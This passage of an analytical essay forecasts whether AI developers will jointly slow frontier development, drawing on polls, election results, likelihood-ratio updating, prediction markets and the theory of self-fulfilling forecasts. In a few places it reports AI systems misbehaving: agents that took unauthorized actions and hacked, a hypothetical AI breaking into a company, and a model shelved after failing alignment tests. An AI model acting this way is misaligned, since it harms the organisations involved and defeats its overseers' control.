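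A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also found 64 percent, but it had asked a different question. In its survey of 2,000 adults, that share did not want superhuman AI developed until it was proven safe and controllable, if at all. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the figure into 30 percent who never want it developed and 34 percent who would accept it once it was shown to be safe. Both groups could support the institute's statement, which would lift the ban under certain conditions. Only the 30 percent clearly support a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar proposed.

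The institute's figure for March 2026 is 69 percent. If it asked another 2,000 people the same question, chance alone would not usually produce a five-point rise, but a change in wording easily could. Dates also need checking, because the institute's press release by Hardin is dated 27 March 2026 but reports the 2025 poll. The release also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent who supported fast, unregulated development as an opponent, even people with no opinion.

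The institute's fuller analysis shows that people hold these positions loosely. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If everyone answered both questions, at least a third supported both. Those people probably wanted more caution in general and had not chosen between slower development and a pause.

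### How wording changes the result

When AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals separately, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents to an online poll of 1,007 likely voters earlier that month had to choose between safety and innovation, and 76 percent chose safety while 12 percent chose innovation (*Trump and AI*, 2026). Many people evidently value innovation but rank safety higher, which separate ratings can't show.

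Polls on the same subject can also differ by more than sampling error. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, described a September poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, one of the state legislators who had asked developers for a pacing framework. Half of the 1,502 registered voters polled said AI was moving too fast, 14 points fewer than in the AP-NORC poll. That poll covered all adults, not just registered voters, and the answer options may have differed too. The poll for a campaigner produced the lower number, so a sponsor's views don't reliably predict which way a poll will err.

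Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) is useful because its question included a tradeoff. Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 80 percent agreed. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American technological leadership and had no obvious reason to want that answer. The Pew Research Center asked a vaguer question in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Half of about 5,000 adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. A concerned person might want better privacy rules but have no view about how fast AI should be developed.

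| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favor |
| Pew, June 2025 | Concern or excitement | 50% more concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | 64% against, at least until proven safe |
| Bores's organisation, September 2026 | Pace of AI | 50% too fast |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation | 76% safety |
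| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI | 64% too fast |

In an October study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

None of these results shows what people would give up for a slowdown. A better question would include a tradeoff, such as "Would you still support a six-month pause if Chinese companies took the lead?" Support would probably fall, but the remaining support would better predict how voters would react once opponents began advertising against a real bill.

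### How much the issue matters to voters

In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that people cared about. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that in October, 3 percent of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the country's most important issue. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI again came last, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

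Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, a figure that Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, takes from Politico. The results are compatible because the questions differ:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal) | AI: 1% |
| What is the most important issue? (NBC, October) | AI data centers: 3% |
| Was this a factor in your vote? (NBC exit poll) | Crucial or major: 56% |

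A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major. If an exit poll listed ten issues and the average voter called six of them major, the average issue would score 60 percent. So 56 percent is hard to interpret until we know how other issues scored. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. The two networks have long shared an exit poll, so this is probably the same finding reported twice.

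An open-ended question is a stricter test of how much weight voters give to AI than one that mentions AI. Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. Respondents have to think of AI unprompted, so a steady rise in the share who name it would be hard to dismiss.

A small group can still matter if it votes on one issue. If half of the 3 percent who put data centers first switched parties over that issue, the margin between two candidates would change by three points, since each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. None of the polls here shows that this many voters switched.

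Data centers are also an imperfect stand-in for frontier AI. Voters complained about electricity bills, water use and the environment. Cygnal's founder heard people in focus groups describe "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". A rule that made data centers pay for their own power might satisfy many of these voters without slowing any AI developer.

### What the midterms showed

On 3 November, voters in 41 places decided local ballot measures about data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Reason's count the day after the vote showed two losses for the opponents. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

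A ballot measure shows which side people take but not how much they care, because they can vote against a data center without giving up a preferred party or tax policy. In an election for Congress, they have to weigh all of these together. One side of an issue could therefore win almost every local measure even if the issue came last among the reasons people gave for choosing candidates.

The results for candidates are harder to interpret because Democrats won almost everywhere. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so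 the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have run these advertisements in their hardest races.

The Public First network comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it supported candidates of both parties who favored AI safety rules. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, according to Gage, so party seems to have mattered far more than AI. Gage warns that party may also explain the record of two groups that between them campaigned against ten candidates, all of whom lost, because most of those candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

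In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. However, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) think AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology, but Hashim's conclusion fits the polls better. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) is compatible with his conclusion, since it calls AI "a newly prominent issue" on which both parties campaigned but does not claim that AI decided the result.

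Legislators may still act as if AI had decided the election. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She has a stake in that reading, but if enough of her colleagues share it, a bill could pass even if the reading is wrong. Hashim expects legislators to be less afraid of the industry's main campaign network, which lost its competitive races, and thinks a law with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass early in 2027. Such a law would still need President Trump's signature, and it might not limit the pace of development.

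Hashim also cites Goldman Sachs's warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity. A shortage of computing power might slow frontier AI even if no developer agreed to slow down. An observer who saw slower progress in 2027 would need to rule out such a shortage before crediting the coalition.

### From opinion to policy

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state and compared it with state law. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on salient issues, which they identified by news coverage.

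Applied to AI, their results suggest that 64 percent support is a poor guide to whether a law will pass, and that a rise in salience should change a forecast more than a few more points of support. The federal government may respond even less than the states did, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. News coverage is also an awkward measure of salience, because it increases when a bill is already close to passing.

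Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) deals with what happens after policy moves. He argued that when people say they want "more" or "less" of something, they are comparing what they want with what they have:

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level a person prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the change the person asks for. He tested the idea on American attitudes to defence and social spending, and found that demand for more spending fell as spending rose.

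The question "Is AI developing too fast?" measures R, the preferred rate of progress minus the actual rate. Suppose a voter would like models to improve by 10 points a year on some index, and they improve by 30. R is −20, and the voter answers "too fast". If a law cuts the rate to 10, the same voter answers "about right", although the preferred rate has not changed. Wlezien's theory therefore predicts that a successful slowdown will reduce the share who say "too fast", which an observer could mistake for a backlash. It also predicts that the share will rise if AI speeds up, even if nobody wants a slower rate than before.

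People can respond only to changes they notice, so if Amodei is right that progress under pacing "will still seem fast", the share may hardly fall. An agreement that slows nothing might lower it more, if people believe the agreement has solved the problem. The AP-NORC interviews ended on 28 September, the day before the White House accord, so they provide a baseline. If a repeat of the poll found a lower share and AI progress had not slowed in the meantime, that would suggest the accord had reassured people.

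In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in public attention. Experts worry about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident of a quick solution. As they gradually realise what a solution would cost, they become discouraged or bored and turn to something else. Downs expected this cycle with problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people, and stop being exciting.

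The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like one of Downs's alarming events. If AI follows his cycle, salience will fall once voters hear what they would have to give up for a slowdown, perhaps during 2027, and a coalition that relies on public pressure will have limited time. But AI may not fit his conditions, because dramatic incidents keep happening and the harm may spread beyond a minority. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Downs illustrated his cycle with examples but did not test it statistically, so I would not commit to a date for the decline. Forecasters can still learn from him that people can stop thinking about a problem without changing their minds about it.

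### What people think others believe

The best evidence that people misjudge each other's opinions comes from climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In it, 69 percent said they would contribute 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but the average guess was that 43 out of 100 people in their country would do so.

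Some people who say they would pay might not, and those guessing may have allowed for this, so part of that gap may not be a mistake about others. If only 50 percent would actually pay, the guesses were 7 points too low. People who have no idea also tend to guess near 50 percent, which makes any large majority look underestimated, but this can't explain an average guess below 50 percent.

The polls on AI described above report people's own views, and none of their published findings shows what respondents think other people believe. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's finding that a majority expected superhuman AI to be built, even though most did not want it until it was proven safe. But that is a prediction about events, which someone might make because they think few people share their view or because they think companies will ignore the public.

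A pollster could measure the gap with two questions about the same act: "Would you vote against a representative who opposed limits on the pace of AI?" and "How many of 100 voters in your district would?" Legislators should answer the second question too. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Politicians may misjudge opinion on AI as well, but the direction is hard to guess because slowing AI is not clearly a liberal or a conservative position.

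Suppose a survey found a large gap, with 64 percent of people supporting a campaign for a slowdown and the average person guessing that 40 percent did. What would happen if everyone learned the true figure depends on F, which might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Share that people expect to join | Share who would then join |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 64% | 60% |

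The campaign's threshold is about 47 percent. If people expect 40 percent to join, only 35 percent do, and the campaign shrinks. If they learn that 64 percent support the campaign and expect all of those supporters to join, 60 percent join at first, and participation settles at around 55 percent. Correcting their expectations moves the campaign past its threshold, but some supporters still don't join.

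The gap makes this difference only because the threshold lies between the guess and the truth. If people had already expected 52 percent to join, the campaign would have grown to the same size without the correction. If the threshold were at 70 percent, the true figure would not have been enough. People may also doubt that supporters will act. If they expected only two-thirds of the 64 percent to join, or about 43 percent in all, the campaign would still shrink. To find out how far it could grow, a pollster would therefore have to ask people what they would do at several levels of participation, as well as what they believe about others.

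## Combining the indicators into a probability

A forecaster who has read the pledges, petitions, bills and polls still has to turn them into one probability. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a base rate, which is the probability before looking at the new evidence.
2. Give each reading a likelihood ratio.
3. Reduce the ratios of readings that share a cause.
4. State a range as well as a single figure.
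5. Write down in advance what would change the estimate, and by how much.

The arithmetic uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. The forecaster multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio and then converts the result back into a probability.

### The base rate

Take a binding joint slowdown within a year, meaning that a law or contract limits the pace of at least three frontier developers. Nothing like it has happened before, so there is little history to use. In May 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus asked, in *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), whether three or more developers would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. None did, and Metaculus recorded the answer as "No" in *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before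 2026?*

Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Three years without a joint slowdown then give a 20 percent chance of one in the next year. That is probably too high, because the only success in the calculation is imaginary. The record itself hardly narrows the estimate. Three years without a slowdown would happen about half the time if the yearly chance were 20 percent, and 86 percent of the time if it were 5 percent.

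The example below starts at 5 percent. That figure and the ratios in this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

### Three readings, one incident

Suppose a forecaster has three readings with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 2. If they are independent, the estimate rises quickly:

| After | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| First reading (ratio 3) | 3 to 19 | 14% |
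| Second reading (ratio 2) | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| Third reading (ratio 2) | 12 to 19 | 39% |

Now suppose that all three readings reflect one alarming incident. An AI system breaks into a company, and within weeks employees sign a petition, legislators introduce a bill and an executive calls for caution. After such an incident, all three reactions are likely whether or not the coalition is near its threshold. The second reading's ratio should therefore measure how much more probable that reading is, given the first, if the coalition is near its threshold than if it is not. Here that ratio is about 1. If the three readings have a combined ratio of only 3, the probability is about 14 percent.

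Real cases usually lie between these two. With ratios of 3, 1.3 and 1.2, the estimate would be 20 percent. A practical way to make the correction is to write the likely cause beside each reading and give each cause one ratio. A frightening accident may actually lower companies' thresholds, so the incident should get its own ratio, but only once.

The correction matters about as much as the choice of base rate:

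| Base rate | Readings together worth 3 | Readings independent (worth 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 20% |
| 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 10% | 25% | 57% |

### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

Suppose the forecaster at 14 percent watches whether a second frontier developer adopts a numerical limit by the end of January. They give this a 40 percent chance if the coalition is near its threshold and a 10 percent chance if it is not. If it happens, the ratio is 4 and the estimate rises to 39 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 60/90, or two-thirds, and the estimate falls to just under 10 percent.

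People often write down how far they would raise their estimate if good news arrives, but not how far they would lower it if expected news fails to arrive. Their estimates then drift upwards whatever happens. The possible rise and fall, weighted by how likely each is, should balance. In this example, the forecaster should expect about a 14 percent chance of seeing the new limit, which would raise the estimate to 39 percent, and an 86 percent chance of not seeing it, which would lower the estimate to 10 percent. The weighted average of those two estimates is about 14 percent, which matches the starting estimate.

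### Ranking the five kinds of indicator

The six tests suggest this order for a typical indicator of each kind:

| Rank | Indicator | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers' conditional pledges | They come from pivotal companies and state a condition | They are vague, and companies can withdraw them |
| 2 | Employee petitions | Signers may risk their careers, and staff numbers give a rough denominator | The largest one stated no condition and had employers' approval |
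| 3 | Bills and co-sponsors | The denominator and the number of votes needed are known | Co-sponsoring costs little, and bills follow the news |
| 4 | Polls | Random samples give a proper denominator | Answering costs nothing, and majorities already wanted caution in 2025 |
| 5 | Open letters | An unexpected kind of signer can be informative | Signing costs little, the denominator is unknown, and totals grow with publicity |

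Conditional pledges are not strong evidence, even though they rank first among the indicators. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training if its models became too capable for it to be certain they were safe. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Four months later, the company published its conditional pledge to slow down.

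The best example of a lower-ranked kind of evidence can also be stronger than a poor example of a higher-ranked kind. A majority-party member signing a discharge petition against the leadership's wishes is better evidence than a chief executive vaguely supporting coordination. A company giving something up, such as a finished model or a planned training run, is better evidence than any of the five kinds.

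### What an observer could have read on 11 September 2026

The day before Amodei's first essay on pacing is a good day to test the method, because the observer already knew about Anthropic's June pledge, the employees' statement, the state legislators' letter and OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training.

Anthropic had also paused some training, though few people outside the company knew until the start of September. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. It had resumed most of the training before it disclosed the pause. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) described it as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Two of the most important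 companies had therefore held back during the same summer, but each was responding to its own models' misbehaviour, and neither had made its pause depend on the other's.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but he acknowledged that AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. He also listed less flattering explanations for the lull, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before selling shares to the public. Those explanations would apply whether or not a coalition was forming, so they bring the lull's likelihood ratio closer to 1.

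Apart from the June pledge, nearly all of this evidence followed the July incidents. A careful observer would have assigned one ratio to the incidents and the reactions to them together, and a separate ratio to the pledge.

### What the next day added

Amodei's essay added one unconditional commitment, to embedded evaluators, and three rival executives endorsed its general direction within nine hours. Two days later, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, asked whether this was a turning point. The essay was modest evidence for a binding slowdown. It made verification, which a joint limit would need, more likely, but nobody accepted a limit that day. The July incident was one of Amodei's two stated reasons for writing, so the estimate already reflected part of the evidence the essay provided.

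### What had followed by early December

OpenAI showed the most restraint in September. It again stopped some training for a time, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, weeks later in November, so it enforced a safety standard without slowing down much.

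Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. It began working with embedded evaluators, but it also released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Ten days later it listed on the stock market and raised $81 billion, which it could spend on faster development. At the end of the month it announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to areas such as alignment.

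Anthropic's delay is more informative than the summer's pauses because, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no specific incident caused it. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. If rivals conclude that investors will tolerate a delay, their own thresholds may fall.

METR found that Anthropic's speed had roughly doubled. At that speed, a developer that stopped completely for six weeks would still do in a year what used to take 92 weeks. Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model, so its overall progress could easily be faster than before anyone called for pacing.

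By 5 December no group of developers had agreed on a limit. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether anyone else would slow down too. Only five days had passed since the announcement, so rivals' lack of response meant little yet.

### The estimate on three dates

The table applies the procedure to a binding joint slowdown by 11 September 2027, with low, middle and high values for each input.

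| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio for the July incidents and the reactions to them | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Ratio for Anthropic's June pledge, given its retreat in February | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Estimate on 11 September | 3% | 14% | 40% |
| Ratio for the essay and the endorsements | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Estimate on 12 September | 3% | 16% | 50% |
| Ratio for restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
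| Ratio for new releases and no agreed limit | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Estimate on 5 December | 2% | 17% | 64% |

Most of these ratios are guesses, but the last one can be partly calculated. If a slowdown will start within the year and is equally likely to do so in any week, the chance that it has not started after 12 weeks is 40/52, or 77 percent. If no slowdown is coming, that chance is 100 percent. The ratio for silence alone is therefore 0.77, and the new releases lower it a little further.

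A range from 2 to 64 percent is too wide to be useful, and its ends apply only if every input is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The usual way to combine them is to take the logarithm of the ratio between each low or high value and its middle value (using odds for the base rate), then square the logarithms, add them up and take the square root, separately for the low and high values. This gives a range of roughly 6 to 35 percent around the middle estimate of 17 percent.

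In the middle column, the most widely reported day of the autumn raises the estimate by two percentage points. The next 12 weeks raise it by about one more, because the restraint and the continued releases almost cancel out.

### When a forecast of "near" was right

Suppose somebody had announced on 11 September that the coalition was near its threshold and would reach it by 5 December. Whether they were right depends on what they meant:

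| Event that would count | Result by 5 December |
|---|---|
| A developer pauses some training for safety | Had already happened |
| The heads of three rival developers endorse pacing | Happened the next day |
| Five frontier developers promise outside assessments | Happened on 29 September |
| A developer postpones a training run without an incident forcing it to | Announced on 30 November |
| Several developers accept a common limit on their pace | Did not happen |
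| A federal law limits the pace of development | Did not happen |

The forecast was right about endorsements, inspection and voluntary delay by one company. It was wrong about a common limit or a law, which is what most people would mean by a coalition to slow AI. A forecast that allowed a full year for these would still be unresolved.

A forecast that joining would become self-sustaining is harder to judge. If it is right, one company's restraint should lead to another's, but neither the summer pauses nor Anthropic's November delay clearly fits that pattern.

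### Markets and other forecasters

Prediction markets let people bet on an event, and the price serves as a rough probability. Several have covered pauses or agreements on AI, but none of those below is about a binding joint slowdown.

The Metaculus question about three developers comes closest. Forecasters put the probability at 10 percent in June 2025 and, according to Metaculus, at 0.5 percent late that year as the deadline approached. But even this question required only a joint statement, which the signers might not have honored.

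Kalshi's market is much broader. Under its *AIPAUSE* rules, it pays out if any one of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price of 13 percent in June 2026 for a pause before 2027. On a plain reading of the rules, OpenAI's two-week pause that summer was enough for a payout.

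Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* includes a narrower question, whether at least the American and Chinese governments will sign an agreement restricting frontier research before 2027. In a Polymarket market about Anthropic alone, traders on 10 October gave a 40 percent chance that the company would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

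| Forecast | Date | Probability | Difference from a binding joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 (Metaculus) | June 2025 | 10% | A statement is enough |
| One of three developers pauses all large training runs before 2026 (Metaculus) | June 2025 | 2.5% | One company is enough |
| The US and China sign an agreement before 2027 (Manifold) | March 2026 | 6% | Both governments must sign |
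| Any of four developers pauses any research before 2027 (Solflare) | June 2026 | 13% | One company and one project are enough |
| Anthropic pauses training in October (24/7 Wall St.) | 10 October 2026 | 40% | One company is enough |

Market questions that don't exactly match a joint slowdown can still limit the estimate of its probability. A joint slowdown for safety reasons would almost certainly involve at least one of Kalshi's four companies pausing something, so it can't be more probable than such a pause. Kalshi's price in June therefore implied a ceiling of about 13 percent for a joint slowdown by the end of 2026. Manifold's price for an agreement between the two governments suggests a floor of about 6 percent, because such an agreement would probably bind several developers. But the two prices were three months apart, and very few people had traded on Manifold's question. Asterisk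 (2026) notes that markets become more accurate as more people bet, so this floor is not very reliable.

Expert panels may also underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters may be better at predicting a slowdown, because that is a political event. But if they expect AI to advance too slowly, they will probably also expect too few of the incidents that push companies to act.

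AI systems are now a cheap alternative to human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The first two model questions are ordinary. The third, which comes closest to asking whether the coalition has crossed its threshold, is conditional. It asks whether more developers would follow if three had already slowed down, so an AI system's answer to it deserves less confidence.

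### Common errors

Counting one event several times causes the largest errors in the estimate. Suppose an observer on 11 September had started from 5 percent and treated OpenAI's pause, Anthropic's pause, the employee petition and the state legislators' letter as four independent readings, each with a ratio of 2. The estimate would have risen to 46 percent. Treating the July incidents and the reactions to them as one reading with a ratio of 2.5 would have raised it only to 12 percent. News coverage encourages double counting because one decision can produce new headlines for days, as Anthropic's decision to delay a training run did.

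Public attention to a slowdown can rise or fall without any change in companies' willingness to slow down, though the two are easy to confuse. When Axios wrote in July that momentum had reached a tipping point, the most visible evidence was a petition and Altman's remark that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Neither committed a company to anything. Anthropic's summer pause, by contrast, was real restraint that outsiders could not see for weeks.

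Pivotal members who say nothing are easy to leave out of the estimate, because they produce no evidence. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the pause Anthropic proposed in June would need both American and Chinese participation. Suppose that four developers who have spoken up are each 80 percent likely to join a long pause, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all four join is 41 percent. If the pause also needs a fifth developer, which has said nothing and is only 10 percent likely to join, the chance falls to 4 percent. More encouraging statements from the first four could not raise it above 10 percent.

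The last error is changing the definition after making the forecast. Anthropic's pause of some reinforcement learning appears to meet Kalshi's definition, but it would not have met the one in Metaculus's question about pausing all large training runs. A forecaster who had the stricter meaning in mind in June could point to the pause in September and claim success. If there is a good reason to change the definition, such as a merger between two of the companies, the forecaster should publish the new version as a separate forecast with its own date and score the old one as written.

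## Deciding whether to announce that the threshold is near

A forecast about a coalition can change the coalition, because the developers, employees and legislators it describes may read it, and many of them act on what they expect others to do. A forecaster with an estimate such as the 17 percent for December therefore has to decide whether to publish it, and in what form.

### Three effects of an announcement

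Suppose a widely trusted person says that a movement is about to tip. People who believe this will expect more people to join. They may also change their personal thresholds. An engineer may think that an employer is less likely to punish a popular opinion, or that the matter has become urgent. A developer may demand more in return for joining after hearing that the coalition's success depends on it. The announcement can also change who takes part, because opponents who had ignored the movement may start to organise against it.

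An invented movement shows how these effects can work against each other:

| Number people expect to join | Number who then join |
|---|---|
| 25 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 35 | 43 |

Suppose the threshold is 30. If people expect 25 others to join, only 20 do, and the movement shrinks. If someone announces that 35 will join and everyone believes it, 43 join and the movement grows. But most people only partly believe announcements. If they start out expecting 25, the announcement has to raise their expectation above 30, more than halfway to 35, before the movement can grow.

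Suppose that 15 of the 43 decide that a movement of 35 can manage without them. Only 28 join, fewer than the 35 expected, so the movement shrinks even though everyone believed the announcement. Opponents could also make it shrink by scaring off only nine of the 43, perhaps with an advertising campaign provoked by the announcement. That would leave 34, one fewer than expected.

The movement can also grow without any change in expectations if people's thresholds fall. If the announcement made joining safer, so that six more people were willing to join at every level of expected turnout, 26 would join when people expected 25.

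Economists call people's decisions strategic complements if each person becomes more willing to act when others act, and strategic substitutes if each becomes less willing. The decisions of Granovetter's rioters are complements, while the 15 who stay at home treat the others' participation as a substitute for their own.

### When a public forecast can come true

A public forecast can still be right even if people react to it. Two papers from 1954 explain why. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, covers public predictions in general, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* covers elections.

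Suppose a pollster finds that a candidate would get 59 percent of the vote if no forecast were published, but some supporters stay home if victory looks certain. The candidate loses half a point for every point above 50 in the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 59 would lower the result to 54.5 and make the forecast wrong, but a forecast of 56 would be accurate because it would lower the result by 3 points, to 56.

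If the result changes smoothly with the published forecast, at least one forecast will match the result it produces. At a forecast of 0 percent, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100 percent it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 100 percent. To find that point, a pollster has to know how strongly voters will react to the forecast. Someone forecasting what AI developers will do can only guess how strongly they will react.

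There may also be several such points. Suppose that in the movement above, 10 people join if people expect 10, and 60 join if they expect 60. Forecasts of 10, 30 and 60 would then all come true if everyone believed them. The forecast of 30 is unstable, since the movement would drift away from it if people expected 29 or 31, but 10 and 60 are stable. The forecaster can't use accuracy to decide which to publish. Someone influential enough to be believed would partly be choosing the outcome, and would look like a good forecaster either way.

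With only a few companies, it may be impossible to announce a correct forecast, because the number slowing down can change only by whole companies. Suppose just one developer is open to slowing down, and only if it expects nobody else to. If the forecast is that none will, this developer slows down and the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is that one will, it assumes the one is somebody else and carries on, so that forecast is wrong too. This can happen only when slowdowns are substitutes, meaning that a developer becomes less willing to slow down as it expects more others to. If every developer becomes more willing instead, at least one forecast will always come true when announced.

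### Field experiments on expected turnout

Researchers can test whether announcing high participation attracts people or keeps them at home. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the pro-democracy march that took place in Hong Kong every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many others in the study they thought would go, and paid them for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students that 17 percent of those in the study planned to go. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

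Students who had guessed too low raised their estimate of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points more than similar students who did not receive the figure, and their attendance was 2.1 points lower. Students who had guessed too high lowered their estimate by about 9.5 points, and their attendance was 6.4 points higher. In both groups, students were more likely to march if they expected fewer others to march.

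The effects are large compared with attendance, but they depend on very few people. The published percentages correspond to 37 marchers among 1,234 students:

| Earlier guess about others' plans | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 | 8 of 585 |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 | 18 of 248 |

The bottom row is quite convincing. The top row is much less so, because if just a few more of the 585 had marched, chance could easily have explained the difference.

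Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why students stayed away from a march they expected to be big. The students may have thought it would send its message without them. They also believed the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march, although they thought a larger march was also more likely to succeed. Finally, joining a small crowd is a stronger way for a student to show commitment to democracy.

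Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Free-Riding for Future*, an experiment with a similar design. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne around the climate strike of 20 September 2019, and told two-thirds of them what share of respondents in their city planned or leaned towards taking part, which was between 32.5 and 36.7 percent. They estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a person's chance of taking part by about 0.67 percentage points.

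That figure probably overstates the effect of large changes in expected turnout, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The information had moved people's expectations by only about five points. Only 11 percent of the sample took part, so applying the figure to a 20-point rise in expected turnout would put attendance below zero.

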